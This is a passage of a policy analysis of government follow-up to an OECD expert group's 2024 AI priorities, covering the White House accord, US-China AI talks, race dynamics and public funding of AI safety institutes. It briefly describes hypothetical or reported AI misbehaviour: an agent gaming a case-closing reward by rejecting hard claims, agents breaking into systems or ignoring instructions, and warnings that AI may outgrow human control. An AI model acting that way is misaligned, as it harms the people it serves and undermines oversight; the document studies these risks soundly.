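The US government prefers to let companies restrain themselves. On 29 September 2026, after a run of AI safety failures, five developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The one-page accord commits each company to four safeguards:

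- internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment
- an internal team that checks that the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that oversees the results

Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei described it as only "a start". The accord contains no penalties but leaves open the possibility of turning the safeguards into law.

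The accord does not limit how fast the companies develop AI, and Gan argues that it will not slow them down, because each company gains as much as before from getting ahead. Audits could still reduce the danger by making the companies do more safety work. In Gan's model, if every lab raised the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%, even though the labs would race harder in response. However, the accord does not require companies to devote more resources to safety.

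The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Gan notes that this may raise antitrust concerns, so even a voluntary agreement to restrain a race can conflict with preserving competition.

### The United States and China

A common rule for American companies would not bind Chinese ones, and opponents in Washington often argue that regulation would give China the lead. The OECD can do little about this because China is not a member and has not signed up to the AI Principles, although the G20, which includes China, endorsed similar principles in 2019.

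At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) calls it "AI".

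*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the leaders finished the summit without a formal AI agreement. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) also reports no major breakthroughs, but some analysts valued the working groups as a way to stop problems from escalating. The channel could help after an accident, when each government might otherwise suspect the other of an attack. It would do much less to slow development. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, which they suggest may also apply to states, each rival needs to know promptly whether the other has stopped, and a channel for reporting incidents does not provide that information.

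The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This is the most specific limit the two countries have announced, but it covers how armed forces use AI, not how fast companies develop it. Neither side has explained how it will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

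A wider deal looks distant. In Shenzhen, Xi urged the US and China to co-ordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American labs to keep their lead. Xi and Trump are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

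Chip restrictions may slow China down, but they are a way to win the race rather than end it. American companies could choose to spend any time gained on more safety work. The restrictions could also convince Chinese officials that the United States would use any pause to pull further ahead.

### Is "race" the right word?

Some researchers, including Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh in 2018, have argued that talk of an AI race is misleading and helps to create the danger it describes. A race has a finish line and a winner, but nobody knows whether AI development has a finish line, and countries can benefit from AI developed elsewhere. If officials believe that the winner will take everything, they may rush, treating safety work as a delay and co-operation as a trick, which leads their rivals to rush too.

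The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the nuclear bomb, is a historical warning about competitive races. Emery and colleagues attribute some of its haste to uncertainty about Germany's progress. They cite Daniel Ellsberg's account that the project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

Leonard Dung and a co-author argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing is not in a powerful country's own interest. They say supporters of racing underestimate the risks, overestimate what the winner would gain, and neglect the alternatives. If they are right, governments could benefit from deciding not to race, even without a treaty.

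The rivalry is real, whatever people call it. Companies lose customers to faster competitors, and the American and Chinese governments want military advantages. But the example of North and South suggests that careless talk of a race can do more harm the more dangerous people think advanced AI is. With a 20% chance of disaster, each company gains by cutting its tests whatever it believes about the other, so changing the language would achieve nothing. With a 40% chance, each company tests if it expects the other to test, and constant talk of a race could destroy that expectation.

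The United States has both competed and cooperated with China on AI. The Trump administration called its July 2025 AI strategy *Winning the Race*, and Trump has said that beating China matters most. But the agreements of September and November 2026 show that both governments would rather manage some dangers together.

### The date and match tests

The Bletchley and Seoul summits preceded the 2024 report, so the OECD was endorsing an effort that governments had already begun. The Paris and New Delhi summits, the White House accord and the agreements between the United States and China came later, but their immediate causes were an established series of summits, a run of safety failures, and diplomacy between two rivals, rather than the report. The Italian authority was applying competition law that long predates the report.

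The governments' pledge in Seoul best matches the priority on competitive races, because common limits on risk are the kind of standard the OECD had in mind. But the pledge fails the date test, and the governments did not follow through on it. The White House accord is a weak match, since it encourages shared safety standards among the main American developers but leaves them free to race. The talks with China involve the right countries but have produced no safety standards for developers. No OECD member government appears to have adopted a binding measure that limits the pace of AI development.

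Governments have stronger legal powers against concentrated power, and the Italian order shows that an authority can use them quickly, but the order matches only the part of the priority about fair competition. Apertus fits the recommendation to support publicly available technology, but the Swiss universities had already begun the initiative behind it in 2023. Neither measure has much effect on who controls the computing power for the most advanced models. Most of the leading developers are based in the United States, where the government has made their lead over China a national policy goal.

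## Public money for AI safety research

The OECD Expert Group's sixth priority is for governments to invest in research on AI safety and trustworthiness. A company racing to release its next model has little reason to pay for research that helps its rivals as much as itself. Britain has the largest published budget for a national institute doing this research, with £240 million for the four years to 2030 and another £120 million announced in October 2026. Canada, the United States, Japan, South Korea and the EU have similar bodies, most with much smaller budgets.

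### The research and the case for public funding

The priority names five kinds of research. Suppose a city council uses an AI agent to decide claims for help with rent.

- Alignment research would try to stop an agent rewarded for closing cases quickly from learning to reject the difficult ones.
- Capability evaluation would check whether the agent could do things nobody asked of it, such as breaking into the tax office's database.
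- Interpretability research would look for the computations that led the agent to refuse a claim.
- Explainability research aims to give claimants reasons they can understand, such as a missing payslip.
- Transparency research works out what outsiders need to know about the agent's training and testing, and how developers can tell them.

The OECD blog post adds accountability, and asks for evaluation of capabilities that could lead to accidents or dangerous uses.

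Companies already do some safety research, because unreliable products sell badly, but they are likely to do too little. For example, a method for detecting when an agent is lying might cost $10 million to develop and save each of five competing companies $4 million. Together they would save $20 million, but no company would recover the cost alone, so each would prefer to wait for another to publish the method. The public would also avoid harm that the companies never have to pay for. A government could fund the method and give it away.

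The argument for public funding is weaker for research that a company would have paid for anyway. One British grant scheme, the Challenge Fund, therefore asks for proposals that would not go ahead without its money, according to the AI Security Institute, which runs it. This condition is right but hard to check, since every applicant has a reason to claim to meet it.

Private donors had left governments plenty of room to fund AI safety research. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, supported about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight work in 2024. Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder.

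### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit. Its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, argued that governments could not make effective AI policy until they understood the technology better. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and does research rather than regulation.

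Ministers renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. They told Parliament that it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The OECD's example of a biased hiring program therefore falls largely outside the institute's remit.

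By mid-2026 the AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

DSIT's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs* (October 2025) includes the £240 million, which averages £60 million a year. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* lists the same £240 million within a £2 billion settlement for the government's AI action plan, so adding the two announcements together would count it twice. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces the extra £120 million but gives no spending period. If that money also has to last until 2030, the institute will have an average of £90 million a year.

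### Grants for alignment research

The institute's largest grant programme is the Alignment Project. It began in July 2025 with more than £15 million and offered up to £1 million for each project (AI Security Institute, *Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI (UK government, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*). Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business and several philanthropic funds also contributed, so not all of the £27 million is public money.

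The AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, in fields including mathematics, learning theory and economics. Fewer than 8% of applicants succeeded, which suggests that a lack of money limited the research more than a lack of interest. If the whole fund went to these 60 projects, the average grant was £450,000, and funding the other 41 shortlisted proposals at that average would have cost about £18 million more. Some of them may not have deserved funding, but £18 million is only 15% of what the institute received in October 2026.

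In February the government promised a second round for the summer. The AI Security Institute later told applicants in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. Researchers who want to move into alignment from other fields, and universities deciding whether to hire them, need more predictable funding.

The Challenge Fund is much smaller, with £5 million for work on AI misuse and on protecting critical systems from failure, and a maximum of £200,000 per project (Government Technology, *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*). Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a separate programme, Safeguarded AI. The teams listed in ARIA's *Funded projects* include specialists in formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification. Such a proof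 would give much stronger assurance than testing, but only if researchers can define precisely what "safe" means for that system.

### What the British money has produced

The AI Security Institute's clearest results are measurements. In 2026 it compared the hacking skills of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with those of closed models. It found that two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. When a dangerous skill appears in a closed model, governments can use this gap to estimate how long they have to prepare before people can get the same skill from an open model and remove its safeguards.

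The institute also ran a study of AI persuasion, published in *Science*, with nearly 77,000 participants. Methods that made chatbots more persuasive on political questions also tended to make their claims less accurate.

At the end of November 2026, the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned the prime minister in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that AI could soon improve itself without human involvement. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes them as seeing "no reliable evidence" that today's safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. They thought AI's capabilities could outgrow people's ability to control them, but called themselves "highly uncertain".

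Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI and offered the institute's expertise to other countries (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 summit in Miami. The founders wanted officials to act on the government's own research in this way, instead of relying on what companies tell them.

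In their letter, the directors also admit that the harder research has not yet succeeded. Transformer reported that when the Alignment Project began, Irving said progress on alignment was too slow for the pace of AI development. The letter suggests that this was still true 16 months later. The funded projects had been running for less than ten months by then, so it is too early to blame them.

### Safety research and other AI spending

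Official announcements often combine funding for research on whether AI is safe with funding for using AI to protect people from other threats. The October 2026 package includes £120 million for the institute, £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and £60 million for a "cyber shield" that will use AI agents to defend computer systems. Neither the laboratory nor the cyber shield mainly addresses the OECD's priority. EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) adds up the named items to £621 million, of which the institute's share is 19%. The Prime Minister's Office later said the Budget provided £500 million for purposes ranging from testing frontier AI to protecting schools and hospitals.

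Britain spends far more on AI research in general. UKRI, the main public funder of British science, has committed £1.6 billion to AI for 2026 to 2030, nearly seven times the institute's original £240 million. UKRI's strategy includes explainable AI, one of the OECD's five subjects, but is mostly about developing and using the technology.

### Institutes in other countries

Canada announced its AI Safety Institute on 12 November 2024, with C$50 million over five years. This was about 2% of the C$2.4 billion that the spring budget had set aside for AI, mostly for computing power. At C$10 million a year, the institute cannot test every new model as thoroughly as a larger body could. It has chosen to share some of the work, and the UK's AI Security Institute lists it and Australia's institute among the backers of the Alignment Project.

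The United States set up an AI Safety Institute within its standards agency, NIST, soon after Britain did. Congress allowed it up to $10 million in 2024. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to both test for national security risks and help American companies. The centre has testing agreements with five leading developers, which give it much more access than one would expect from its first budget.

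Japan opened its AI safety institute in February 2024 inside a public agency for information technology. The institute soon published guides to evaluating AI systems and to "red teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The institute's costs are hard to separate from the agency's. South Korea's institute opened on 27 November 2024 at a state electronics laboratory. In the EU, the AI Office is both a regulator and a member of the international network of institutes. It buys some of its expertise from outside, and in 2025 it invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million to help it assess the risks of general-purpose models.

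| Body or programme | Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 2025 | £240 million to 2029/30 | Testing and research |
| UK AI Security Institute | October 2026 | Extra £120 million, period not stated | Testing, research and technical standards |
| UK Alignment Project | July 2025 to February 2026 | £27 million, including private money | Alignment grants |
| UK Challenge Fund | 2025 | £5 million | Grants on misuse and system failure |
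| Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | C$50 million over five years | Research and testing |
| US AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Up to $10 million for the year | Setting up the institute |
| South Korea, through its institute | November 2024 | $7.2 million over four years | Research on AI-generated content |
| EU AI Office | 2025 | About €9 million | Outside help in assessing models |

Some of these figures cover a whole institute and others a single programme, and the EU also pays for relevant work through its general research budget, so they should not be read as a ranking. They do show that Britain's institute is much better funded than Canada's, even allowing for the size of the two economies.

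### The international network

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments promised to connect their AI safety institutes. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, with members from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content, including the South Korean money listed in the table.

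The members also began testing models together. This matters because two institutes can get different results from the same model if they word the questions differently, translate them badly or score the answers differently. A company could then quote whichever result it preferred. In later exercises the members tested AI agents, which are harder to test because small changes to their tools can change what they do.

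In December 2025 the members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as co-ordinator. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names. The new name describes what the members mostly do, and a group devoted to measurement is easier for the Trump administration to support. But the OECD's priority covers finding ways to make AI safe as well as measuring how dangerous it is, and even if the network agreed on how to test for deception, someone else would still have to work out how to prevent it.

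### Public budgets beside company spending

Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported capital spending of about $91 billion in its annual results for 2025, roughly 750 times the £90 million the British institute can spend in a year. The institute's £90 million is about $121 million at the exchange rate used in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which converts £120 million to $161 million.

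The comparison is crude because Alphabet's capital spending goes mostly on servers and data centres, which also run its search engine and cloud business, while much of the institute's money pays for people. A better comparison would be with what companies spend on safety research, but they rarely publish that. If a company spent 1% of $91 billion on safety, that would be $910 million, more than seven times the institute's annual budget.

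Governments are unlikely to match such sums, but they may not need to. The cost of employing a mathematician to work on alignment theory does not depend on how much companies spend on data centres. Public money probably does the most good when it funds inexpensive work that companies have little reason to do, or work whose results are more valuable when produced independently. Companies will still run most experiments that require training very large models.

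### Dependence on the companies

Independence is the weak point of the public institutes. The British institute tests the most powerful models before their release, but it needs developers to give it access. A company that disliked the results could later offer less testing time or a less capable version. Members of Parliament have asked whether the institute should have legal powers. *AI Security Institute* (Parallel Parliament, 2025) records that the minister Feryal Clark replied in July 2025 that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use, and that Baroness Lloyd made the same point in October when asked about binding regulatory functions. In November 2026 the prime minister was still asking companies to be transparent rather than ordering them to be.

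Money and equipment add to the dependence. OpenAI and Anthropic help to fund the Alignment Project, and they are giving the new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in model credits and other support, twice what the government is spending on it. According to EconoTimes, the support is in resources and services, not cash. If the laboratory builds its methods around the two companies' models, switching to others may be expensive.

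Supporters of the arrangement can reply that an institute without access would know much less. Staff who test a model before release may find a fault while the developer can still fix it, whereas outsiders could find it only afterwards. The institute has also published conclusions unfavourable to the industry, including a warning that current safety techniques may be inadequate. This is only modest evidence of independence, because the heads of AI companies give similar warnings. A public finding that a company should not release a particular model would be stronger evidence.

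The objection is most serious for tests of unreleased closed models. Researchers don't need a developer's permission to study an open-weight model, as the institute did in its comparison of hacking skills, or to work on the mathematics of alignment. The EU offers a remedy for closed models, since its AI Office can legally demand to examine a general-purpose model. Britain could keep its co-operative arrangements and add a similar power for cases where co-operation fails. The risk is that companies would then share only what the law required.

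### The date and match tests

Most of the institutes were set up or announced before the 2024 report, so it cannot have prompted them. Britain, the United States, Japan and the EU already had theirs, and Canada announced its institute two days before the report came out. South Korea's opened 13 days afterwards, but the government had promised it in May. The Alignment Project, the Challenge Fund and the British budget decisions of 2025 and 2026 came after the report. Hürriyet Daily News reports that concern about security incidents during tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had grown in the months before the October 2026 increase. That concern is a more obvious explanation for the increase than the report's two-year-old list of priorities.

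Government action matches this priority more closely than most of the others, because governments are paying for the research that the OECD named. The Alignment Project fits best, and the institutes' testing provides the capability evaluations that the OECD called for. The table lists no comparable programme dedicated to interpretability or explainability. The OECD set no spending target, so even Canada's C$10 million a year counts as a match. But the British institute's own directors doubt that the techniques available in late 2026 are good enough for what is coming.

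## Whether governments used the expert group's report

No national government appears to have cited the 2024 report as a reason for a law, strategy or spending programme. English-language searches of the web, news and research papers for the report's title, its digital identifier (DOI) and the expert group's name found no national government document that mentions the report. The group's work reached governments indirectly, but this was mostly its scenarios of the future, not its ten priorities.

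### Citations in official documents

The searches did not separately cover G7 and G20 texts, public consultations or impact assessments, and they could have missed footnotes in long PDFs. They also left out documents in languages other than English, so the result is more reliable for Australia, Britain and the United States than for Germany, Japan or South Korea. This gap matters most for South Korea, because the detailed decrees under its AI Basic Act came late enough for the report to have influenced them.

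An official document can mention a report without relying on it. If a ministry lists the report among 40 sources at the end of a consultation paper, that shows only that someone in the ministry knew of it. If an impact assessment compared two liability rules and gave the report's advice as a reason for choosing one, that would be evidence that the government used the report.

The only official text found to cite the report is the OECD's own, by Perset and colleagues. They cite the 2024 report in their introduction as a source for the risks of AI, and describe the ten priorities as "illustrative" in the title of a box. They recommend governing a fast-changing technology through foresight, public engagement and flexible rules, but do not ask governments to adopt the ten priorities.

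Economists seem to have made little use of the report either. In June 2026 EconPapers, an online index of economics research, showed no citations for the OECD (2024) paper. This is weak evidence, because much writing on AI policy appears in law journals and think-tank reports that an economics index may not cover.

A better test is a document whose writer had good reason to know the OECD's work on AI. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe regularly reviews the OECD's activities, together with members of parliament from OECD countries outside the Council. In September 2026, one of the Assembly's committees adopted a draft resolution based on *The role of the OECD in evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) by Marietta Karamanli, a French parliamentarian. The paper cites about 40 OECD texts and describes the AI Principles and the OECD's main databases, but it mentions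 neither the expert group nor the 2024 report.

Karamanli's subject was the future of work, which partly explains the omission. But retraining is one of the expert group's ten priorities, and the draft resolution also asks governments for it. The resolution calls for employers to assess the impact of AI systems on workers before introducing them, and for effective competition so that a few large companies do not become more dominant. Although the texts overlap, the committee does not appear to have borrowed from the expert group. Karamanli's footnotes instead cite the OECD's research on employment, productivity and education.

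In July 2025 Karamanli, the rapporteur, met the OECD's secretary-general and several senior staff, including Audrey Plonk, who had supervised the paper by Perset and colleagues. Karamanli and the OECD chose the theme together. If OECD staff had regarded the ten priorities as central to their advice to governments, this would have been a natural occasion to promote them.

### How governments have used the AI Principles

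Governments sometimes acknowledge that they drew on the OECD's work, so it is possible for a report to pass this test. The OECD's review for ministers (2024) gives several examples involving the AI Principles and related work. Israel and the United Kingdom wrote principles for AI across all sectors that reflect the OECD's. Japan referred to the AI Principles in major initiatives, including when it framed discussions at its AI Strategy Council. The US standards agency NIST used the OECD's system for classifying AI in its guide to managing AI risks.

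The strongest example of lawmakers using the OECD's work is still the definition of an AI system in the EU AI Act, because comparing it with the OECD's definition shows what they took. The OECD had precise wording that the lawmakers needed and other countries already accepted. The expert group's ten priorities offer much less to copy. A lawmaker who agrees that liability rules should be clearer still has to decide who should pay, for what kind of harm, and on what proof.

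The comparison is a little unfair because the Principles had been in force for five years when the OECD compiled these examples, while the 2024 report is only two years old. The governments that adopted the Principles had also promised to try to carry them out, so officials had a reason to show that they were doing so, but they have no similar reason to cite a policy paper.

### What the missing citations show

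Some invented numbers help show how strongly the missing citations suggest that governments didn't use the report. If official records cited an OECD report for 30% of the measures it shaped, and a search in English found half of those citations, the search would find a citation for only 15% of the measures the report had shaped.

Finding no citation for a single law is weak evidence that the report didn't influence it. Someone who first put the chance of influence at 20% should lower it only to about 18%. But if the report had shaped ten measures, and the chances of finding each citation were independent, the search would find no citations only about 20% of the time. The missing citations are therefore stronger evidence against wide influence than against influence on any one law.

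The timing and causes of government measures are also evidence of whether governments used the report. Many of the measures that resemble its priorities came before it, and most of the later ones have an obvious cause of their own, such as the Grok scandal or the breach of the Australian Medicare portal. A government that has just suffered a break-in by an AI agent has little need for an OECD paper to justify rules on AI safety.

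### Officials who could have carried the ideas home

The report's most direct unofficial route to governments was through the delegates to the Working Party on AI Governance (AIGO), who were due to review the draft before publication. Perset and colleagues describe them as mainly the national officials responsible for AI policy, so the review would have shown the ten priorities to people who draft strategies and advise ministers. According to the OECD's summary, AIGO met for two days in June 2024, immediately before the expert group did, and its delegates could stay for the group's discussion.

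Officials had a second chance to see the list of priorities when OECD staff circulated the paper by Perset and colleagues to AIGO and to committees on digital policy, regulation and investment. Perset and colleagues thank the American delegation in particular for its insights. By the end of 2024, the priorities had probably reached officials in several parts of many member governments.

Reading a list of priorities during a review doesn't mean a government will act on them, and governments can also influence a report while reviewing it. For example, a delegate who asked for softer wording on red lines would have been shaping the report to suit a government's policy. AIGO also has another text to promote, the AI Principles. The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Futures Concept Note* (2023) describes the working party's job as helping governments to implement them.

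Michael Schönstein, the group's co-chair from the German Federal Chancellery, had a more direct way to bring its ideas into policy, because the Chancellery co-ordinates policy across the whole German government. If any member government used the group's ideas without citing them, it was most likely Germany's.

There is little sign that Germany used the expert group's report. Its new product liability law implements an EU directive that was finished before the report appeared, and its bans on AI uses come from the EU AI Act. German officials could have used the group's ideas in negotiations in Brussels, for example on the nudification ban, but no public evidence of this has emerged. Germany had also supported the OECD's work on AI and employment since 2020, as Karamanli notes, so the German government and the OECD had been exchanging ideas long before the group existed.

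### The scenarios and the Global Strategy Group

The best-documented use of the group's work was inside the OECD. Its Global Strategy Group, in which senior officials from member countries discuss long-term questions, held a meeting on the futures of global AI governance. In November 2024 Schönstein told the experts that their scenarios had been "a key input" to the meeting, according to the OECD's summary.

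This is evidence of influence on what senior officials discussed, though it comes from one of the group's own chairs. It does not show that those officials adopted the ten priorities. A scenario describes how events might unfold, such as international rivalry leading developers to neglect safety. Two governments can take that scenario equally seriously and draw opposite conclusions, one seeking a treaty and the other trying to outpace its rivals.

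Governments that read the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also encounter the OECD's thinking about the future. This second edition, published in February 2026, drew on new research by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute for its scenarios and forecasts. World leaders at the Bletchley summit had asked for an international scientific report to give them evidence for decisions on general-purpose AI.

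Yoshua Bengio, who leads that project, presented a draft of the first edition at the expert group's sixth meeting. In the discussion afterward, experts talked about the need to keep reports on the science of advanced AI clearly separate from reports on policy. This separation makes the science more acceptable to governments that disagree about regulation. It also means that a scientific report can include the OECD's scenarios without its advice on liability or red lines.

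### From priorities to scenarios

After finishing the list, the group could have worked out how governments might put each priority into practice. Several members wanted something like this. In June 2024 some asked for recommendations on the concentration of power, especially over computing. One suggested that companies that rent out computing power might intervene when a customer's AI project raised warning signs, much as banks can freeze an account when a card payment looks fraudulent. But this would have given a new supervisory role to some of the companies whose power worried the experts.

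Others wanted to study artificial general intelligence, in case it arrived by 2027 or sooner. Sceptics replied that the subject already received too much attention and that large technology companies encouraged this attention to raise money. The chairs proposed a "narrow, deep, and unique" strategy, which meant choosing a few topics where the group could add something that other bodies could not.

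One topic was risk thresholds, the levels of danger or capability at which developers or regulators must act. Of the group's topics, this came closest to a question governments were trying to answer, since 27 countries had just promised in Seoul to identify such levels. The OECD surveyed 166 people from its network of AI experts and received 45 responses to a public consultation.

Respondents agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that different purposes call for different thresholds. They wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify and authorities could enforce. But they disagreed about what should happen when a system crosses one, and many of the dangers are hard to measure. Experts at the November meeting distinguished how much risk a society should accept, which is a question of values, from how much risk a system poses, which is partly a question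 of fact. A government that asks scientists to set a threshold may be asking them to answer both questions.

At its sixth meeting, held the day the report came out, the expert group also considered three projects for 2025. One would have classified AI agents and studied their effects, and another would have collected methods for designing safe AI. The third would have taken stock of red lines in high-risk industries and looked for new ones that were technically achievable and politically feasible. Only the third closely followed one of the ten priorities.

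The participants settled on scenarios instead. According to the OECD's summary, the experts wanted to concentrate on methods for studying the future, which they saw as the group's comparative advantage, and to avoid repeating work under way elsewhere. These are sensible reasons, and the summary records no objection from governments to the project on red lines. But the choice meant that the group was already turning to other work on the day the OECD published the priorities the group had advised on.

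The question of red lines came up again on the OECD's website a year later, in a blog post that gave only its authors' views. This fits an approach that Francesca Rossi, another of the chairs, had outlined in June 2024. Formal OECD publications would cover subjects on which members' full support added the most value, and blog posts or working papers would suit more exploratory ideas.

### The work on AI capabilities and agents

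The group held its seventh meeting online on 17 March 2025 and launched two projects. Schönstein presented a plan for four scenarios of what AI would be able to do: a plateau, incremental advances, substantial advances and transformative advances. The group would gather evidence for and against each scenario, estimate its likelihood and consider its implications for policy.

The OECD records that the experts liked the approach but argued about its scope. Some thought that describing capabilities alone was not enough, because the same AI system could have very different effects depending on whether it reliably did what people wanted, how many companies had something similar, and which rules applied. Others replied that scenarios with too many variables become impossible to compare. The proposed compromise was to begin with technical capabilities and add the social and political setting later.

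The compromise made the scenarios more rigorous but postponed the part governments most needed. A minister who learns that AI may soon do a month of skilled work unaided still has to decide how to respond, which depends on the factors the group had set aside. Some of the experts warned that it would be hard to draw policy advice from capabilities alone.

They also questioned the original target year of 2035 because advances might come much sooner, and suggested looking at 2027 and 2030 as well. In February 2026 the OECD published four scenarios that run to 2030.

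The second project was about AI agents. An Anthropic employee demonstrated how the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet model could help congressional staff by analysing legislation, suggesting policies and drafting emails. Rossi then described three things an agent does. It acts on the world, for example by transferring money. It consults sources and uses tools. It also chooses which sources and tools to use, which can introduce bias without the user noticing.

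Participants briefly discussed liability, the first of the ten priorities, asking whether the user or the developer should be responsible when an agent ignores instructions. This question was more specific than the one in the 2024 list, and it later applied to the break-ins by AI agents in 2026. But the project's stated aims were to compare definitions of agents and collect examples of their use, so it was not designed to answer the question.

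The OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026), published that September, addresses the second of those aims. It uses interviews with organisations in several regions and industries to examine how they build, use and govern agents. Its abstract does not mention the expert group, so it is unclear whether the paper came from the group's project or from other OECD work.

### What the OECD measures

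The OECD exerts much of its influence by comparing countries, and it has built its comparisons around the AI Principles. *The OECD.AI Index* (2026), released on 19 February, measures countries' AI capabilities and their progress in carrying out the Recommendation that contains the Principles. The index is a composite of many indicators, some from the OECD's existing data on AI and others new.

The index should cover part of the ten priorities, because some of them overlap with the Principles. The overlap is clearest on training workers, and the Principles also cover research and risk management in general terms. But they contain no recommendation on liability, red lines, competitive races or the political dangers of concentrated power. A country that banned social scoring might get some credit for having an active AI policy, but the OECD would have no basis in the Recommendation for scoring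 it higher for the ban itself.

Measuring capabilities could even work against the expert group's priority on AI races. A government can climb the ranking by acquiring more computing power and AI companies, and so be rewarded for keeping up with its rivals. That is reasonable in an index of capabilities, but nothing in the Principles would reward it for agreeing with those rivals to slow down.

The AI Policy Toolkit helps officials map their government's existing policies, identify its priorities and find examples from other countries, according to Karamanli. An official who wanted to write liability rules for AI might find useful models there, but the toolkit does not score governments or check whether they have followed the expert group's list of priorities.

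The OECD also runs a monitor of AI incidents, which uses machine learning to find and classify reports in the international press. It could in principle show whether harm falls after governments act, but Perset and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the media probably makes the data incomplete and unrepresentative. A rise in recorded incidents could mean that AI is causing more harm or only that journalists are paying more attention. The OECD planned to add court rulings, regulators' decisions and reports from the public to the monitor.

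Some of the ten priorities would be easy to track. The OECD could ask each government how much it spends on AI safety research, whether its law treats software as a product, and which uses of AI it prohibits. Progress on curbing races between AI companies is much harder to measure, because nobody can observe how quickly the companies would have released their models if governments had not intervened.

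Karamanli's draft resolution proposes a scorecard with which the OECD would compare countries on more than how widely they use AI. It would include the share of organisations that involve workers when they introduce AI, the share of systems assessed for their effects on rights and working conditions, and access to training. These measures are close to the expert group's priorities on civil society, risk management and skills, although the committee reached them without using the group's list.

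### How business and civil society responded

Law firms and the trade press covered the report mostly as news. In one version of its guide to AI regulation, White & Case gives it a single sentence, saying that it stresses the need for proactive governance. This is unsurprising, since a law firm's clients want to know what they have to do, and the report imposed no duties on them.

PPC Land covered the priorities at greater length and described liability rules that would encourage innovation and hold companies to account. It attributed the list to the expert group, as the OECD itself sometimes does. The box in the paper by Perset and colleagues, for example, lists the items as "prioritised by" the group. Readers could easily have taken the list for a programme that some of the world's best-known AI researchers had jointly endorsed.

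Emerj's *GPAI and OECD AI Groups Merge*, by contrast, is mainly about institutions. Daniel Faggella, who runs the AI research company Emerj, had attended the plenary of the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) in Paris just before the experts met. GPAI, an international initiative on responsible AI, was merging with the OECD's AI programme. Knowing which body would now set the agenda was useful to businesses that hoped to influence AI policy.

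Civil society groups seem to have said little in public about the ten priorities. They have put more effort into OECD texts that provide some means of holding companies to account, as in OECD Watch's long campaign over the due diligence guidance. Companies have engaged most with the Hiroshima reporting framework, where they can publish an account of their own practices. The priorities gave neither group much to act on, because they were addressed to governments and included no procedure for complaining that a government had ignored them.
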